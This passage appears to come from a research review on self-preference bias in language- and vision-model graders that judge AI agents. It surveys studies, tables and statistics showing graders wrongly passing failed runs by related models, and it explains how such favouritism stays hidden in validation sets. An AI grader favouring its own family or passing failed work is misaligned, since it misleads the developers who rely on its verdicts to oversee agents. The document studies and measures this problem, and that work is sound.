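For example, two models might each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and would give the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so c_exp is about 0.653. If both are actually right on 70% and give the same wrong answer on 10%, they agree on 80% of questions, and κₚ is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. κₚ would be lower if the models failed the same questions but gave different wrong answers.

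Goel and colleagues compared nine judges with 39 models on 8,707 difficult questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 subjects. The models answered each question twice, once by choosing an option and once in their own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure similarity and accuracy. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct solution. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

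Across all models, the correlation between a model's similarity to a judge and the score that judge gave it averaged 0.84. Accurate models tend to resemble strong judges and also deserve higher scores, so bias does not explain all of that correlation. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and were statistically significant for every judge.

This is still a correlation. Models that make similar mistakes may also write in similar ways, and the multiple-choice scores don't perfectly measure the quality of the free-text answers. An experiment that changed only the wording of a wrong answer would better separate the effect of shared errors from that of style.

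Pombal and colleagues report another suggestive result, from programming. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own programs had failed, against an average of 1.9% for programs by unrelated models. Strong models' mistakes are harder to spot, which explains some of the gap. But on tests that both GPT-5 and a comparison model had failed, GPT-5 was still about five times as likely to pass its own program as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and about twelve times as likely to pass its own as Qwen3-235B's, though the margins of error are wide. One plausible reason is that GPT-5 misunderstood the problem both when it wrote the program and when it judged it. Recognition and familiarity also remain possible explanations, because the analyses of them covered only open models.

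Judges from different families also share errors. Pombal and colleagues looked at criteria that every model's output had failed, so any pass verdict was wrong. Judges from five families passed the same criteria more often than chance would predict. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable. Choosing a judge from another company may therefore reduce shared errors without removing them.

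Roytburg and colleagues tested for self-preference by substituting wrong answers, and the self-preference that remained appeared in tasks such as language understanding, instruction following and translation. Shared errors could contribute to it, because a judge may be more likely to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself.

### What this predicts for screenshots and yes-or-no verdicts

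The four explanations make different predictions about which failed runs a related grader will wrongly pass.

| Explanation | Extra wrong passes should occur when | Changing only the agent's text should |
|---|---|---|
| Self-recognition | The grader identifies the run as its own, or a label says so | Reduce them if the text reveals the author |
| Familiarity | The text is easy for the grader to predict, whichever agent wrote it | Reduce them |
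| Inheritance through training | The agent learned from the grader's outputs, especially from many of them | Reduce them if the inherited habits are in the text |
| Shared errors | The grader misreads the same task or screenshot as the agent | Make little difference |

Self-recognition and familiarity should affect the grader mainly through the text the agent writes. Most VLMs accept images but produce only text, so they don't assign a probability to a screenshot as they do to a sentence. A grader also normally sees one run at a time, and in the summary experiments, recognition was harder when models saw only one output at a time.

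When the grader gives a yes-or-no verdict, a slight preference for an agent's style changes the result only if the run was already close to the grader's threshold. A shared misreading can make a complete failure look like a clear success, as in the calendar example. Favouritism based on style should therefore appear mostly in borderline runs, while shared errors should also lead the grader to confidently pass failed runs.

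None of these experiments used screenshots. The programming and instruction-following results support predictions about yes-or-no verdicts on text, but they don't show whether a grader can recognise a relative's pattern of clicks or whether predictable actions make it more lenient. The experiments also didn't test whether an agent's inherited habits still influence the grader when it can't see the agent's written reasoning. The prediction about shared errors applies most directly to screenshots, because two models can misread a page as easily as a sentence, but Goel and colleagues tested it only on written questions.

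### Tracing an agent's relations

Before looking for any of these effects, a developer needs to know which graders are related to the agent. Model names aren't enough to establish this, but the agent's technical report may identify its base model, the teacher models whose outputs it learned to copy, the models that filtered its training data and any reward model that scored its attempts during training.

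Microsoft's Fara-7B shows why each link matters. *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's development in enough detail to trace most of these links.

| Link | Question to ask | Fara-7B | Related graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Which model did training start from? | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen models |
| Teacher | Whose runs did the agent learn to imitate? | A multi-agent system that used OpenAI models | OpenAI models |
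| Data filter | Whose verdicts decided which runs to keep? | Three model-based verifiers, with costs reported for OpenAI models | Probably OpenAI models |
| Reward model | Whose scores guided reinforcement learning? | None, since training used only examples to imitate | None through this link |

The teacher was built on Magentic-One, a system in which one agent plans and another operates the browser. Awadallah and colleagues mention GPT-4o, o4-mini, o3 and GPT-5 in these roles, but don't state in the main text how many training runs came from each. Fara-7B learned from the browser agent's reasoning as well as its actions, across 145,603 runs and about a million steps. It therefore had many examples of OpenAI models' prose to learn from, which an OpenAI grader might favour.

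The data filter could let an agent learn mistakes as well as style. One verifier compared the actions and answer with the task, one scored the run against a rubric, and one checked selected screenshots. Their verdicts matched human judgments 83.3% of the time, with a false pass rate of 16.7% and a false fail rate of 18.4%. If half the runs had succeeded, about one in six accepted runs would have been a failure. An agent trained on the accepted runs could learn a mistake that the verifiers missed, and a similar grader could later miss the same mistake.

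The evaluation also used related models, with GPT-4o grading Fara-7B on WebVoyager and o4-mini grading it on two other benchmarks. GPT-4o put Fara-7B's success rate on WebVoyager at 73.5%, while human annotators put it at 62% on separately generated runs. This gap isn't proof of favouritism. People also gave the other agents lower scores than GPT-4o did, so general leniency could explain much of it.

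The human agreement figures for the Universal Verifier also come from a related pair of models. Its grader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and Fara-7B come from different companies, but Fara-7B had learned from OpenAI models.

A Qwen grader would be related to two computer-use agents, Fara-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Both started from the same Qwen model, though UI-TARS-1.5-7B went through extensive reinforcement learning. Comparing only these two agents could therefore hide a preference that the grader has for both.

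Developers need to repeat this check when an agent changes. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes a new data pipeline in which the main teacher uses GPT-5.4 and three verifiers must approve a run before it enters the training set. The teacher's own history also matters because Li and colleagues found that a preference could pass through an intermediate model. If a report doesn't name a teacher or filter, the accurate entry for that link is "unknown".

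## Evidence from related graders and agents

A direct test of self-preference in VLM graders would need agent runs with screenshots, from both related and unrelated agents, and human labels for all the runs. No published study seems to have all of these. In some of the closest studies, models judge captions or programs instead of agent runs. Others use real agents but give the grader only text. The one comparison of agents on web tasks with screenshots has no human labels for the more closely related agent.

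### Judging text about an image

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) tested whether self-preference disappears when the judge can check a text against a picture. Twelve models that accept images, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, each wrote a one-sentence caption for 4,500 images. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions from 0 to 100, once with human-written captions for comparison and once without, which produced 1,296,000 scores.

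The researchers standardised the average scores twice. If sᵢⱼ is the average score that judge j gives to captions by model i, they calculated

zᵢⱼ = (sᵢⱼ − average for judge j) / standard deviation for judge j

bᵢⱼ = (zᵢⱼ − average for captions by i) / standard deviation for captions by i

The first formula removes differences in how strict the judges are, and the second removes differences in how good the captions are. When i and j are the same model, b measures self-preference. A positive value means the model rated its own captions higher than the twelve judges did on average.

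All twelve models had positive values, both with and without the human captions. If each sign were a coin toss, all twelve would be positive about once in 4,096 tries. GPT-4o had one of the lowest values with human captions, at 0.55, and had 1.08 without them. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 2.64 with them and 1.84 without, and InternVL2.5-8B, a small open model, had about 3.0 in both cases.

These values measure how far a judge stands out from the others, not the size of its bias in points. Because the second formula divides by the spread among the judges, no value can exceed √11, or about 3.3. A judge would reach that limit if the other eleven agreed exactly and it rated its own captions even slightly higher. InternVL2.5-8B stood out almost as much as the scale allows, but its bias in points could still be small. The values also depend on which other judges are included. The value for Qwen2.5-VL-7B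 rose from 0.49 to 0.93 when Koyama and colleagues left out LLaVA-1.5, which had given Qwen's captions unusually low scores.

The study also found preferences between related models. Four of the twelve models contain a Qwen language model, although they come from different developers and three of them, Molmo, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision, have names that don't suggest a connection. In nine of the twelve pairings between these four, the judge gave a higher score than average. Of the 495 possible groups of four models, only one had more such pairings, and a few had the same number. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured two later LLaVA models, one of which was trained partly on LLaVA-1.5's training data. However, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 strongly favoured each other despite having no publicly known connection, so a preference between two models doesn't prove that they are related.

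In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a caption that described some wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. It then gave this caption full marks, while most other judges scored it below their own averages. The model may have misread the image the same way when writing and judging, as the shared-error explanation predicts. But the researchers picked this single example as an illustration, and a preference for the caption's wording could also explain the high score.

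The measure of bias uses no human judgments of these captions, so a model that rated its own captions unusually high may sometimes have been right. The task also differs from grading an agent. The judge reads a single sentence written by one of the models, while an agent's grader sees mostly web pages that none of the compared models wrote and must work out what happened between screenshots. Still, the results suggest that a judge can favour its own text about an image even when it is given the image.

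### Yes-or-no criteria with known answers

Pombal and colleagues studied yes-or-no verdicts on single criteria, a task closer to an agent grader's. Twelve models answered prompts and then judged all the answers, including their own. For two of the three prompt sets, programs had already established the correct verdicts. One was IFEval, which has 541 prompts with formal instructions, such as to avoid commas. The other was a part of LiveCodeBench with 177 programming problems and 5,685 tests, where the judge had to say whether a program would pass each test.

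The next table shows LiveCodeBench results for seven of the judges. The self ratio is the ratio of false pass rates described earlier. The family ratio is calculated the same way, but with other models from the judge's family in place of the judge.

| Judge | Accuracy on all programs | Self ratio | Family ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 | 11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
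| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 0.8 | 1.2 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge but also had by far the largest ratios. Its family ratio implies that when programs from GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, failed a test, GPT-5 wrongly passed them about 22% of the time. The rate was 38% for its own programs and 1.9% for those of unrelated models. A developer who validated GPT-5 on programs by all twelve models would see 97% agreement with the correct verdicts. GPT-5's errors on its own and GPT-oss-120B's programs hardly lower that figure, because the tests those programs failed are a small part of the set.

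Strong models' mistakes are harder to spot, so Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately the twelve judges had assessed them and recalculated the self ratio within each group. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in the three hardest groups, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was between 1.3 and 2.8 across all four. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell to 1.1 in the hardest group, which is compatible with no self-preference. Difficulty therefore explains some of GPT-5's excess and may explain all of GPT-oss-120B's on the hardest programs.

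The bias was much smaller on IFEval. Self ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two judges were clearly above 1. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, but its margin of error ran from 0.48 to 2.53, so it may have judged its own answers more strictly than others. Checking whether an answer contains a comma requires little interpretation, while predicting what a program will do requires several steps of reasoning, where a model can repeat its original mistake. Many agent tasks require both kinds of judgment. A grader can read an item's name off the screen, but it must reason about whether the item meets all of the user's conditions.

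More reasoning didn't remove the bias on IFEval. With its default settings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 84% of the criteria correctly and had a self ratio of 0.98. At low, medium or high reasoning effort, its accuracy rose to 92%, but the ratio also rose, to about 1.6. The ratio goes up whenever a judge improves more on other models' outputs than on its own, even if it makes fewer errors on both.

The third set, HealthBench, grades answers to medical questions on less objective criteria. After allowing for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself an extra 4.6 points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11. The Gemma judge also gave the two larger Gemma models an extra 6 to 8 points. Self-preference was stronger for some topics, such as communication and emergency referrals, than for criteria about following instructions. But the standard for correct grading on HealthBench was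 a majority vote of five models, so a judge that disagreed with it wasn't necessarily wrong.

None of these tests includes screenshots or actions. The judge also saw the complete answer or program, whereas an agent's record may omit information that determines the outcome. Still, the programming results are the best evidence that self-preference can occur in yes-or-no verdicts even when there is an objectively correct answer, and that high accuracy across many models can hide it.

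### Rating agents that act on a database

The largest study of related graders with real agents, *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), tested 25 customer-service agent configurations built on models from six companies. Each agent spoke with a simulated customer and could look up and change the records of a shop or an airline. State checks determined whether the agent had done what the customer needed, though on some retail tasks a model also assessed part of the result. Two Claude models and two GPT models graded about 3,700 of these conversations, including the agents' tool calls, on a scale from 1 to 7.

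The study applied the difference-in-differences method to two pairs of graders. Compared with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 was 0.75 points more generous to Claude agents than to the other agents. The difference was 0.67 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared with GPT-5.4. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute these differences to the Claude graders' preference for their own family.

But the method only compares two graders, so GPT-5.5 could also have caused the difference by grading Claude agents too harshly. The state checks can help show which grader caused it. The next table gives the average rank of each company's agents, calculated from the published ranks, where 1 is best and 25 is worst.

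| Agents from | Configurations | By state checks | By Claude Opus 4.8 | By GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 5.5 | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 4 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 10.8 |
| Mistral | 6 | 19.3 | 18.0 | 18.8 |
| Meta | 4 | 21.0 | 23.0 | 22.0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the Claude agents about two places lower than the state checks did, and GPT-5.5 ranked them five places lower. GPT-5.5 put two Qwen agents with success rates of 57% and 59% ahead of both Claude Opus 4.6 agents, which succeeded on 84% and 87% of tasks. Judged by task success, the Claude grader underrated its relatives in the ranking, but less than GPT-5.5 did.

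The two graders, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both gave the top three places to the GPT agents. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the GPT-5.5 agent first and one of the Claude Opus 4.6 agents sixth, although both succeeded on 84% of tasks. Bodhwani and colleagues interpret the high ranks as a shared preference for the GPT agents' style. But the graders were also supposed to consider the quality of the service, so the GPT agents may have ranked higher partly because they gave better service, which the state checks didn't measure. GPT-5.5 may have favored the GPT agents because they belong to its own family, but this is hard to tell because the Claude grader gave them identical ranks.

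Bodhwani and colleagues emphasise that the bias left the overall ranking intact. Claude Opus 4.8's ranking of the agents correlated at 0.94 with the ranking from the state checks, partly because the agents' success rates ranged so widely, from 28% to 87%. The published average grades for the eleven most successful agents all fall between 4.68 and 5.62, although the study doesn't say which grader gave them. If Claude Opus 4.8's grades were equally close together, a shift of 0.75 points could move an agent from near the bottom of this group to near the top.

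The graders had trouble comparing agents of similar ability, even leaving model family aside. When two agents' success rates differed by less than ten percentage points, Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the less successful one in 31% of pairs, compared with 0.9% when the difference was larger. None of the four graders ranked the top eleven agents reliably. The high overall correlation is therefore weak evidence that a related grader can choose between two good agents, which is the choice developers usually have to make.

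Three people in the study also rated their satisfaction with 150 conversations without knowing the outcome. Of the 40 conversations they scored at least 5 out of 7, 23 (57.5%) had failed, compared with 57.3% of all 150, so high-scoring conversations were no more likely than others to have succeeded. In one set-up, a step limit cut off every conversation before the agent could finish, yet the agent's average satisfaction score was still 4.64.

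The three people's ratings were consistent with one another, and Claude Opus 4.8 reproduced them well, with a correlation of 0.85. However, the people rated how satisfying the service was, and their ratings contained almost no information about whether the task was done. A developer could easily mistake this agreement for adequate validation of the grader. People may still be able to recognise a failed task when asked to look for one.

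When Claude Opus 4.8 graded with the tool calls visible and instructions to consider whether the agent had resolved the task, it gave at least 5 points to 1,460 conversations, including 292 of the 1,485 that had failed. The implied false pass rate at this threshold is about 20%. This figure combines all 25 agents, and the 0.75-point difference is in average scores, so neither shows whether the grader passed failed Claude runs more often than others. The study also has no screenshots, and its six Claude agents used only three different models.

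### Individual errors instead of overall scores

A grader could be lenient with a related agent by overlooking its mistakes. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 225 trajectories from retail customer service and data analysis. The agents ran on GPT-oss-20B and Qwen3-235B. The graders were the larger GPT-oss-120B, at low and high reasoning effort, and Qwen3-235B itself. They read each step with only the earlier part of the trajectory for context and reported any errors they saw. People then checked 1,131 of these reports against the full trajectory.

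The graders didn't report significantly fewer errors by agents from their own family. This is weak evidence against favouritism, because the number of reports also depends on how many errors each agent made. If the Qwen agent made fewer errors than the GPT agent, a Qwen grader could report fewer without favouring it, or could overlook some without the count looking unusually low.

The published counts allow a better comparison on the retail tasks, where both agents attempted the same set. The next table counts only reports in which people agreed that the grader found a real error, even if the grader explained it badly.

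| Grader | Real errors found in GPT-oss-20B's steps | Real errors found in Qwen3-235B's steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B, high effort | 195 | 119 |
| GPT-oss-120B, low effort | 130 | 115 |
| Qwen3-235B | 105 | 77 |

If the Qwen grader were lenient toward the Qwen agent, it should find a smaller share of that agent's errors than of the GPT agent's. It found 54% as many errors as GPT-oss-120B at high reasoning effort when grading the GPT agent and 65% as many when grading the Qwen agent, the opposite of what self-preference would produce. Compared with GPT-oss-120B at low effort, it found 81% as many for the GPT agent and 67% as many for the Qwen agent, which fits self-preference. Because the direction depends on GPT-oss-120B's reasoning effort, these counts don't support a conclusion either way.

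A grader can also favour its family by being unfair to other agents. At high effort, people rejected 11% of GPT-oss-120B's reports about the related GPT agent and 24% of those about the Qwen agent. They rejected similar shares of the Qwen grader's reports about the two agents, 10% and 11%. At low effort, however, they rejected 41% and 44% of GPT-oss-120B's reports, so the apparent unfairness nearly disappeared.

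Pisupati and colleagues had people review only the errors that at least one grader reported, so nobody counted the errors that every grader missed. Models from both families may miss the same errors. The study also concerns single steps, but an agent can recover from an error and still complete its task.

*Mind the Gap* (Masoero, 2026), an Amazon study of customer support, describes an agent that answers questions from a product's documentation. An automated step extracted 1,121 factual claims from 192 of the agent's answers. Three judges from other model families compared each claim with a human engineer's reply to the same question. A judge from the agent's own family did the same separately, to test for favouritism.

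| Verdict on the agent's claims | Majority of three unrelated judges | One judge from the agent's family |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 245 | 279 |
| Incorrect | 57 | 164 |
| Correct, as a share of both | 81% | 63% |

The related judge accepted 34 more claims than the majority did, but it also rejected 107 more, which on balance hurt the agent. Most claims went beyond anything the engineer had written. The three unrelated judges usually marked these claims as impossible to verify, while the related judge was more willing to accept or reject them.

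This is evidence against a simple tendency to approve a related model's statements, but it has several weaknesses. A single judge from any family can be more decisive than a majority, because a majority needs at least two judges to agree. It would be fairer to compare the related judge with each of the others separately. The study also had no second agent from another family, so the related judge might have been even stricter with an unrelated one. The judges only compared one text with another, so they had little need for background knowledge they might share with the agent. Masoero labelled 51 of the claims himself to check the panel and found only fair agreement, with a kappa of about 0.3.

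### Resistance to a misleading note

Some graders can investigate by running code, querying a database or opening files. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether such graders would believe a false statement about the run. Each grader assessed a run three times without the statement and three times with it, as a note saying that an expert had reached the opposite verdict. The note changed up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct, depending on the grader and the set of tasks.

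Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed fewer of its correct verdicts than Claude Opus 4.7 did on two sets of programming and terminal tasks. Sonnet 4.6 had also been the agent in those runs, and Brown and colleagues mention in a footnote that the result is consistent with self-preference.

Self-preference doesn't clearly predict a lower rate of changed verdicts. A grader that favours its own runs should be less swayed by a note claiming that a successful run failed, but more swayed by one claiming that a failed run succeeded. The reported rate combines both cases, so whether it rises or falls depends on the mix of successful and failed runs in the set.

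On SWE-Bench-Verified, notes claiming success changed more correct verdicts than notes claiming failure. The other four sets showed the opposite pattern. Only SWE-Bench-Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0 had runs by Sonnet 4.6, and a reversal caused by self-preference would be expected on both. Brown and colleagues suggest instead that the graders may have seen SWE-Bench-Verified's tasks in training, or that the passing tests in its runs made a claim of success more believable.

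Claude Opus 4.7 is also a poor comparison, because it belongs to the same family as Sonnet 4.6. The two may simply differ in how readily they defer to authority on programming tasks. A real test would compare how Sonnet 4.6 and an unrelated grader respond to both kinds of note, on runs by Sonnet 4.6 and by another agent attempting the same tasks. The footnote is a reason to run such a test, but it shouldn't count as a finding of self-preference.

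### Web agents without human labels

For graders that read screenshots, the most useful result would be a table of false pass rates for each combination of grader family and agent family. OSReward has suitable runs and labels but reports its graders' results for all agents together. No such table appears to exist for OSWorld-Pro either. No 2026 system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks, appears to report whether the model favours its own agents when it grades their screenshots.

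Microsoft's work on the Universal Verifier offers partial evidence of this bias. Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier's verdicts with those of each benchmark's own grader on runs by Fara-7B and by an agent based on GPT-5. On Online-Mind2Web, the benchmark's grader, WebJudge, passed 49% of the GPT-5 runs that the verifier had failed, but only 23% of the Fara-7B runs that the verifier had failed. WebJudge runs on OpenAI models, so it appears to be about twice as lenient with an agent based on a related model.

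A shared origin is one possible explanation. However, Fara-7B is also related to OpenAI's models, because it learned from their runs. Both agents are therefore related to OpenAI's models, and a large difference between them would mean that belonging to the same family matters much more than learning from its outputs. The preference leakage experiments don't suggest this, because the judges favoured their own students much more than students of another model in their family. But the experiments didn't compare a student with a family member directly, so they can't rule it out.

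GPT-5 may also fail in less obvious ways. A weak agent often gets stuck or runs out of steps, while a strong one is more likely to reach a plausible result that violates one of the user's conditions. In the earlier tests with human labels, WebJudge's false pass rates also tended to be higher for the two strongest agents, one of which was built on Claude. Ability could explain a substantial difference between Fara-7B and GPT-5, but those tests don't show that the difference would be this large.

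Using the Universal Verifier as the reference can also make WebJudge's correct passes look like errors. On the 106 human-labelled Fara-7B runs from Online-Mind2Web, the verifier wrongly failed 31% of the successful runs and wrongly passed 8% of the failed ones. When it wrongly fails a run that WebJudge correctly passes, the comparison counts a false pass by WebJudge. This happens more often with a better agent, because there are more successful runs for the verifier to fail.

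A calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose WebJudge passes 20% of true failures and 88% of true successes for each of two agents, the verifier has the error rates above for both, and the two graders' mistakes are independent. The weaker agent succeeds in 20 of 100 runs and the stronger in 60.

| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| True successes that the verifier fails | 6.2 | 18.6 |
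| True failures that the verifier fails | 73.6 | 36.8 |
| All runs that the verifier fails | 79.8 | 55.4 |
| Of these, runs that WebJudge passes | 20.2 | 23.7 |
| Apparent false pass rate | 25% | 43% |

WebJudge's actual false pass rate is 20% in both columns, but the verifier's mistakes make it look like 25% for one agent and 43% for the other. The invented success rates alone produce an 18-point gap, while the gap in Microsoft's comparison is 26 points. The remaining difference could come from subtler failures, a shared origin, or success rates that differ from those assumed here.

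The reference could also hide favouritism. GPT-5.2 is closely related to GPT-5 and may accept GPT-5's misreadings of a task. If GPT-5.2 passes a failed GPT-5 run for this reason and WebJudge passes it too, the comparison doesn't count WebJudge's pass as an error, so WebJudge's actual false pass rate on the GPT-5 runs could be higher than the measured rate.

Even for Fara-7B alone, WebJudge with o4-mini had a false pass rate of 40% when compared with human labels for the 106 runs, but 23% when compared with the verifier. The choice of reference may not be the only cause of this 17-point gap, because the two figures come from different sets of runs and the people had seen the verifier's verdicts. Still, a gap that large for a single agent makes it hard to attribute a 26-point gap between two agents to a shared origin.

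## What a small human-labelled set can establish

Human labels can show whether a grader is more lenient with a related agent, but only if people label enough of that agent's failed runs. Validation sets usually contain few failed runs, so the grader's overall agreement with human labels can be high even if it wrongly passes a large share of them.

### A bias that barely moves the agreement rate

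Suppose a grader assesses two agents, one related to it and one unrelated, that each succeed on half of their tasks. It passes 90% of each agent's successful runs. It also passes 10% of the unrelated agent's failed runs and 20% of the related agent's.

| | Unrelated agent | Related agent |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Successes passed | 90% | 90% |
| Failures passed | 10% | 20% |
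| Measured success rate | 50% | 55% |
| Agreement with people | 90% | 85% |

The related agent looks five points better than an equally good competitor. If the related agent supplies a tenth of the labelled runs, the grader's agreement with the human labels over the whole set is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 85%, or 89.5%, compared with 90% without the related agent. Kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.79. A reader would not be able to tell from these small drops that the grader passes the related agent's failures twice as often as the competitor's.

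Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, reports a real case with the same structure, although it compares prompts instead of agents. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, under six different prompts. An automatic scorer marked whether each answer made an unsupported claim. On a balanced sample of 288 answers, the scorer matched the reference labels 92% of the time, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. On 300 matched cases, the difference between two prompts was 9.3 points according to the scorer and 2.3 according to the reference labels. The study shows how uneven errors distort a comparison, but its reference labels came from another language model, so it doesn't measure how well the scorer agrees with people.

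A judge can also agree closely with human labels because the set contains hardly any failures. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge deciding whether descriptions were faithful agreed with human labels on 102 of 105 responses. It had marked all 105 as faithful, including the only three that humans had labelled unfaithful.

### Correcting the measured success rate

A developer who knows the grader's error rates can work back to the true success rate. Let p be the true success rate, t the share of successes that the grader passes (its true pass rate) and f its false pass rate. Then

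measured rate = t × p + f × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for judge models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the error rates.

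With the related agent's own error rates, the correction gives (0.55 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), which is 50%, the right answer. With the unrelated agent's error rates, it gives (0.55 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or about 56%. Pooling the whole labelled set gives a false pass rate of 11%, which also leads to about 56%. Both of these estimates are further from the true figure than the uncorrected 55%.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, explains why a borrowed correction can do harm. Let D be the true difference between the two agents' success rates and J the value of t − f for the agent that supplied the error rates. The differences in error rates between the agents distort the comparison by

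δ = Δt × p + Δf × (1 − p)

where Δt and Δf are the changes in t and f from the agent that supplied the error rates to the new agent, and p is the new agent's true success rate. The error in the raw comparison is δ − (1 − J) × D. After the borrowed correction, it is δ / J. In the example D is zero, δ is 5 points and J is 0.8, so the error grows from 5 points to 6.25.

Correcting one model's score with another's error rates does more damage when the judge is poor, because J is then small. Li tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues where automated tests decide whether an agent's code change works. Three judge models read the issue and the change. Their median false pass rates across 35 agents were between 40% and 66%, which implies a J of roughly 0.2 to 0.4. Using one agent version's error rates to correct the next version's score raised the average error of the comparison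 from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

On AgentRewardBench, the set of expert-labelled web runs, the same procedure raised the error from 4.3 to 6.7 points. Corrections also add random noise, so Li simulated graders whose error rates didn't depend on the agent. None of the simulations produced as large an increase.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case in which correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates strengthened a wrong conclusion. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Mistral Large's raw verdicts put Gemma 3 behind by 12.7 points, and the correction widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The raw verdicts of a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, put Gemma 3 behind by nearly as much, 11.5 points, even though the two are from the same family. Error rates can therefore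 differ a great deal between models for reasons other than favouritism. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but with Mistral Large as judge, the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

Researchers sometimes apply error rates measured on one kind of data to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrects a model's count of similar comments in pairs of human-written reviews, although the labelled set contained no such pairs. It calls the assumption that the error rates carry over "plausible but untested". A developer who measures a judge's error rates on an unrelated agent's outputs and applies them to a related agent's outputs makes the same kind of assumption, but has more reason to doubt it because the judge may favour the related agent.

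### How many failures it takes

The remedy is to measure the related agent's own error rates, but a small set holds few of its failures. If the labelled set in the example has 300 runs, the related agent supplies 30, of which 15 are failures. The grader should pass about three of them, and 3 / 15 is 20%, which happens to be exactly right. The uncertainty around it is very large. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for small counts, is

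[f̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(f̂(1 − f̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where f̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of failures and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For three false passes in 15 failures, it runs from about 7% to 45%. Putting those limits into the correction, with everything else fixed, gives a true success rate anywhere between 58% and 22%. With a set of 100 runs there would be five failures and one false pass, and the interval would run from 4% to 62%.

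The set can also make the related agent look harmless. A grader that passes 20% of failures in the long run has about a one in six chance of passing at most one of these 15 failures, in which case its measured false pass rate would be 7% or less.

To distinguish false pass rates f₁ and f₂ in separate groups of runs, a developer needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [f₁(1 − f₁) + f₂(1 − f₂)] / (f₁ − f₂)²

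failures in each group. This gives 80% power, meaning a study of that size would detect the difference four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level. For 10% and 20%, n is about 200. Since both agents fail half the time, people would have to label 400 runs from each. At the 47 minutes a run that OSReward's labelling took, this comes to more than 600 hours.

The required sample is larger when the rates are closer to 50%. Crayton calculates that distinguishing a rate of 20% from one of 30% takes 292 negative cases per group. The lowest and highest rates in that study, 2.6% and 33.3%, came from 38 and 21 answers. Even this difference wasn't statistically significant once Crayton allowed for the 15 possible comparisons between prompts. *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models anticipate users' needs, acknowledges that its human check has only about four items for each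 combination of model and trigger, too few to estimate kappa for each model.

An exploratory analysis by Li comes closest to a direct test of self-preference in graders that see screenshots, and it shows how much a far larger set can establish. It used existing verdicts on 1,106 expert-labelled runs from AgentRewardBench. A Claude 3.7 grader passed the Claude agent's failures 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 10.7. This gap alone is weak evidence of self-preference, because the 15 evaluators in the study, one of them a set of rules, also passed Claude's failures more often, by 5.0 points on average. The Claude grader exceeded that average by less than a point.

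The results for other families were mixed. A Llama grader passed the Llama agent's failures 7.9 points less often than other agents' failures, a gap again close to the average for all evaluators. A Qwen grader passed the Qwen agent's successes 10.8 points more often, with an interval from 2.0 to 20.2. Li examined 14 such combinations and considers the results compatible with a modest effect or none. More than a thousand labelled runs were not enough to establish or rule out a self-preference of a few points.

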